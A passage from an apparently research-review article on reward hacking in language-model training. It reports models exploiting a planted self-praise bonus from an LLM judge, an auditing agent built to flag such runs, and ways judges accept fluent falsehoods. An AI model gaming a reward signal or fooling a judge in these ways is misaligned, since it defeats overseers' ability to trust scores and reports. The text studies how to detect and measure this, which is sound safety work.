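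The bonus is known by construction, but the quality of the responses is not, because a language model still judges the other part of the score. Two of the researchers checked its judgements on a sample from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the language model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests on separate benchmarks also support the view that exploitation did harm. On HealthBench, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the model trained without a bonus.

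### An auditor tested only on guilty runs

Wang and colleagues used the six exploited runs to test an auditing agent. The agent reads prompts, rubrics and responses from different stages of training, looks for habits that become more common, and narrows down when they began. It sees the total score of each response but not how the judge reached it, and it has no access to the bonus, the separate quality score or the list of planted preferences.

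The agent flagged all six runs. Its estimate of when exploitation began was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the gradual layout run. General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six but estimated the timing less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which looked at samples from each stage in isolation, missed three.

In all six runs, however, the model exploited the bonus during training, so an agent that flagged every run would also have scored six out of six. Wang and colleagues had two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus, and others with no bonus, but they report no results for the agent on any of these. Its false-positive rate is therefore unknown. Its recall is also uncertain, because six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%.

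The accurate timing is some evidence that the agent was reacting to the planted preference, but its diagnoses are less reassuring. A version using a larger Qwen model got the timing right to within 15 steps in the run with warm closing phrases, but blamed long-windedness. It also attributed one of the self-praise runs to a formatting template. Responses change in style during ordinary training too, so the agent may report a plausible problem in a run that has none. If few runs have a real problem, even a modest false-positive rate would make most of its alarms wrong. Running it on the existing clean runs would be a cheap first check, at about five cents per audit.

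### Criteria without a certificate

Nobody can list in advance every response that violates a criterion such as "helpful, factual and clear". An evaluator could write a certificate for each question, as Qin and colleagues did, but for an open-ended question this amounts to writing a more detailed rubric, and the verifier would then share that rubric's mistakes. Three capable verifiers disagreed by a factor of more than two even when they had explicit requirements and a closed set of documents. There is little reason to expect them to agree more closely on clarity or helpfulness.

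A judge's failures in these experiments are a better guide to its performance on such criteria than its successes are. If a judge has the reference answer to a sum and still accepts a colon as correct, it would be rash to trust it to grade essays without testing it on them first. A judge that rejects every empty response may still accept a fluent falsehood, such as the made-up policy that Liu and colleagues' "gold standard" judge accepted.

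Error rates from these experiments hardly generalize, because they depend on which flaws the researchers chose to test. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that even a complete list of a judge's flaws, with an acceptance rate for each, would not show which flaws an attacker will use.

Evaluators can still use this method by planting known exploits among the responses they send to a verifier. In the earlier example of a shop with a 30-day return period, they could take 50 correct replies, change the period to 60 days in each, and count how many the verifier flags. This measures the verifier's recall on invented facts without any human labelling. It would probably overstate recall on real attacks, because attackers keep whatever works, while planted errors haven't been selected that way. To measure recall on the exploits that matter most, evaluators should keep only the altered replies that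 the judge still scores highly.

Planting is less useful for measuring false positives. The rate that matters is the false-positive rate on failed attacks, and nobody can produce these on demand, because someone has to decide that each attack failed. People therefore have to read and label these responses, and a planted test can at most save them from labelling the obvious exploits.
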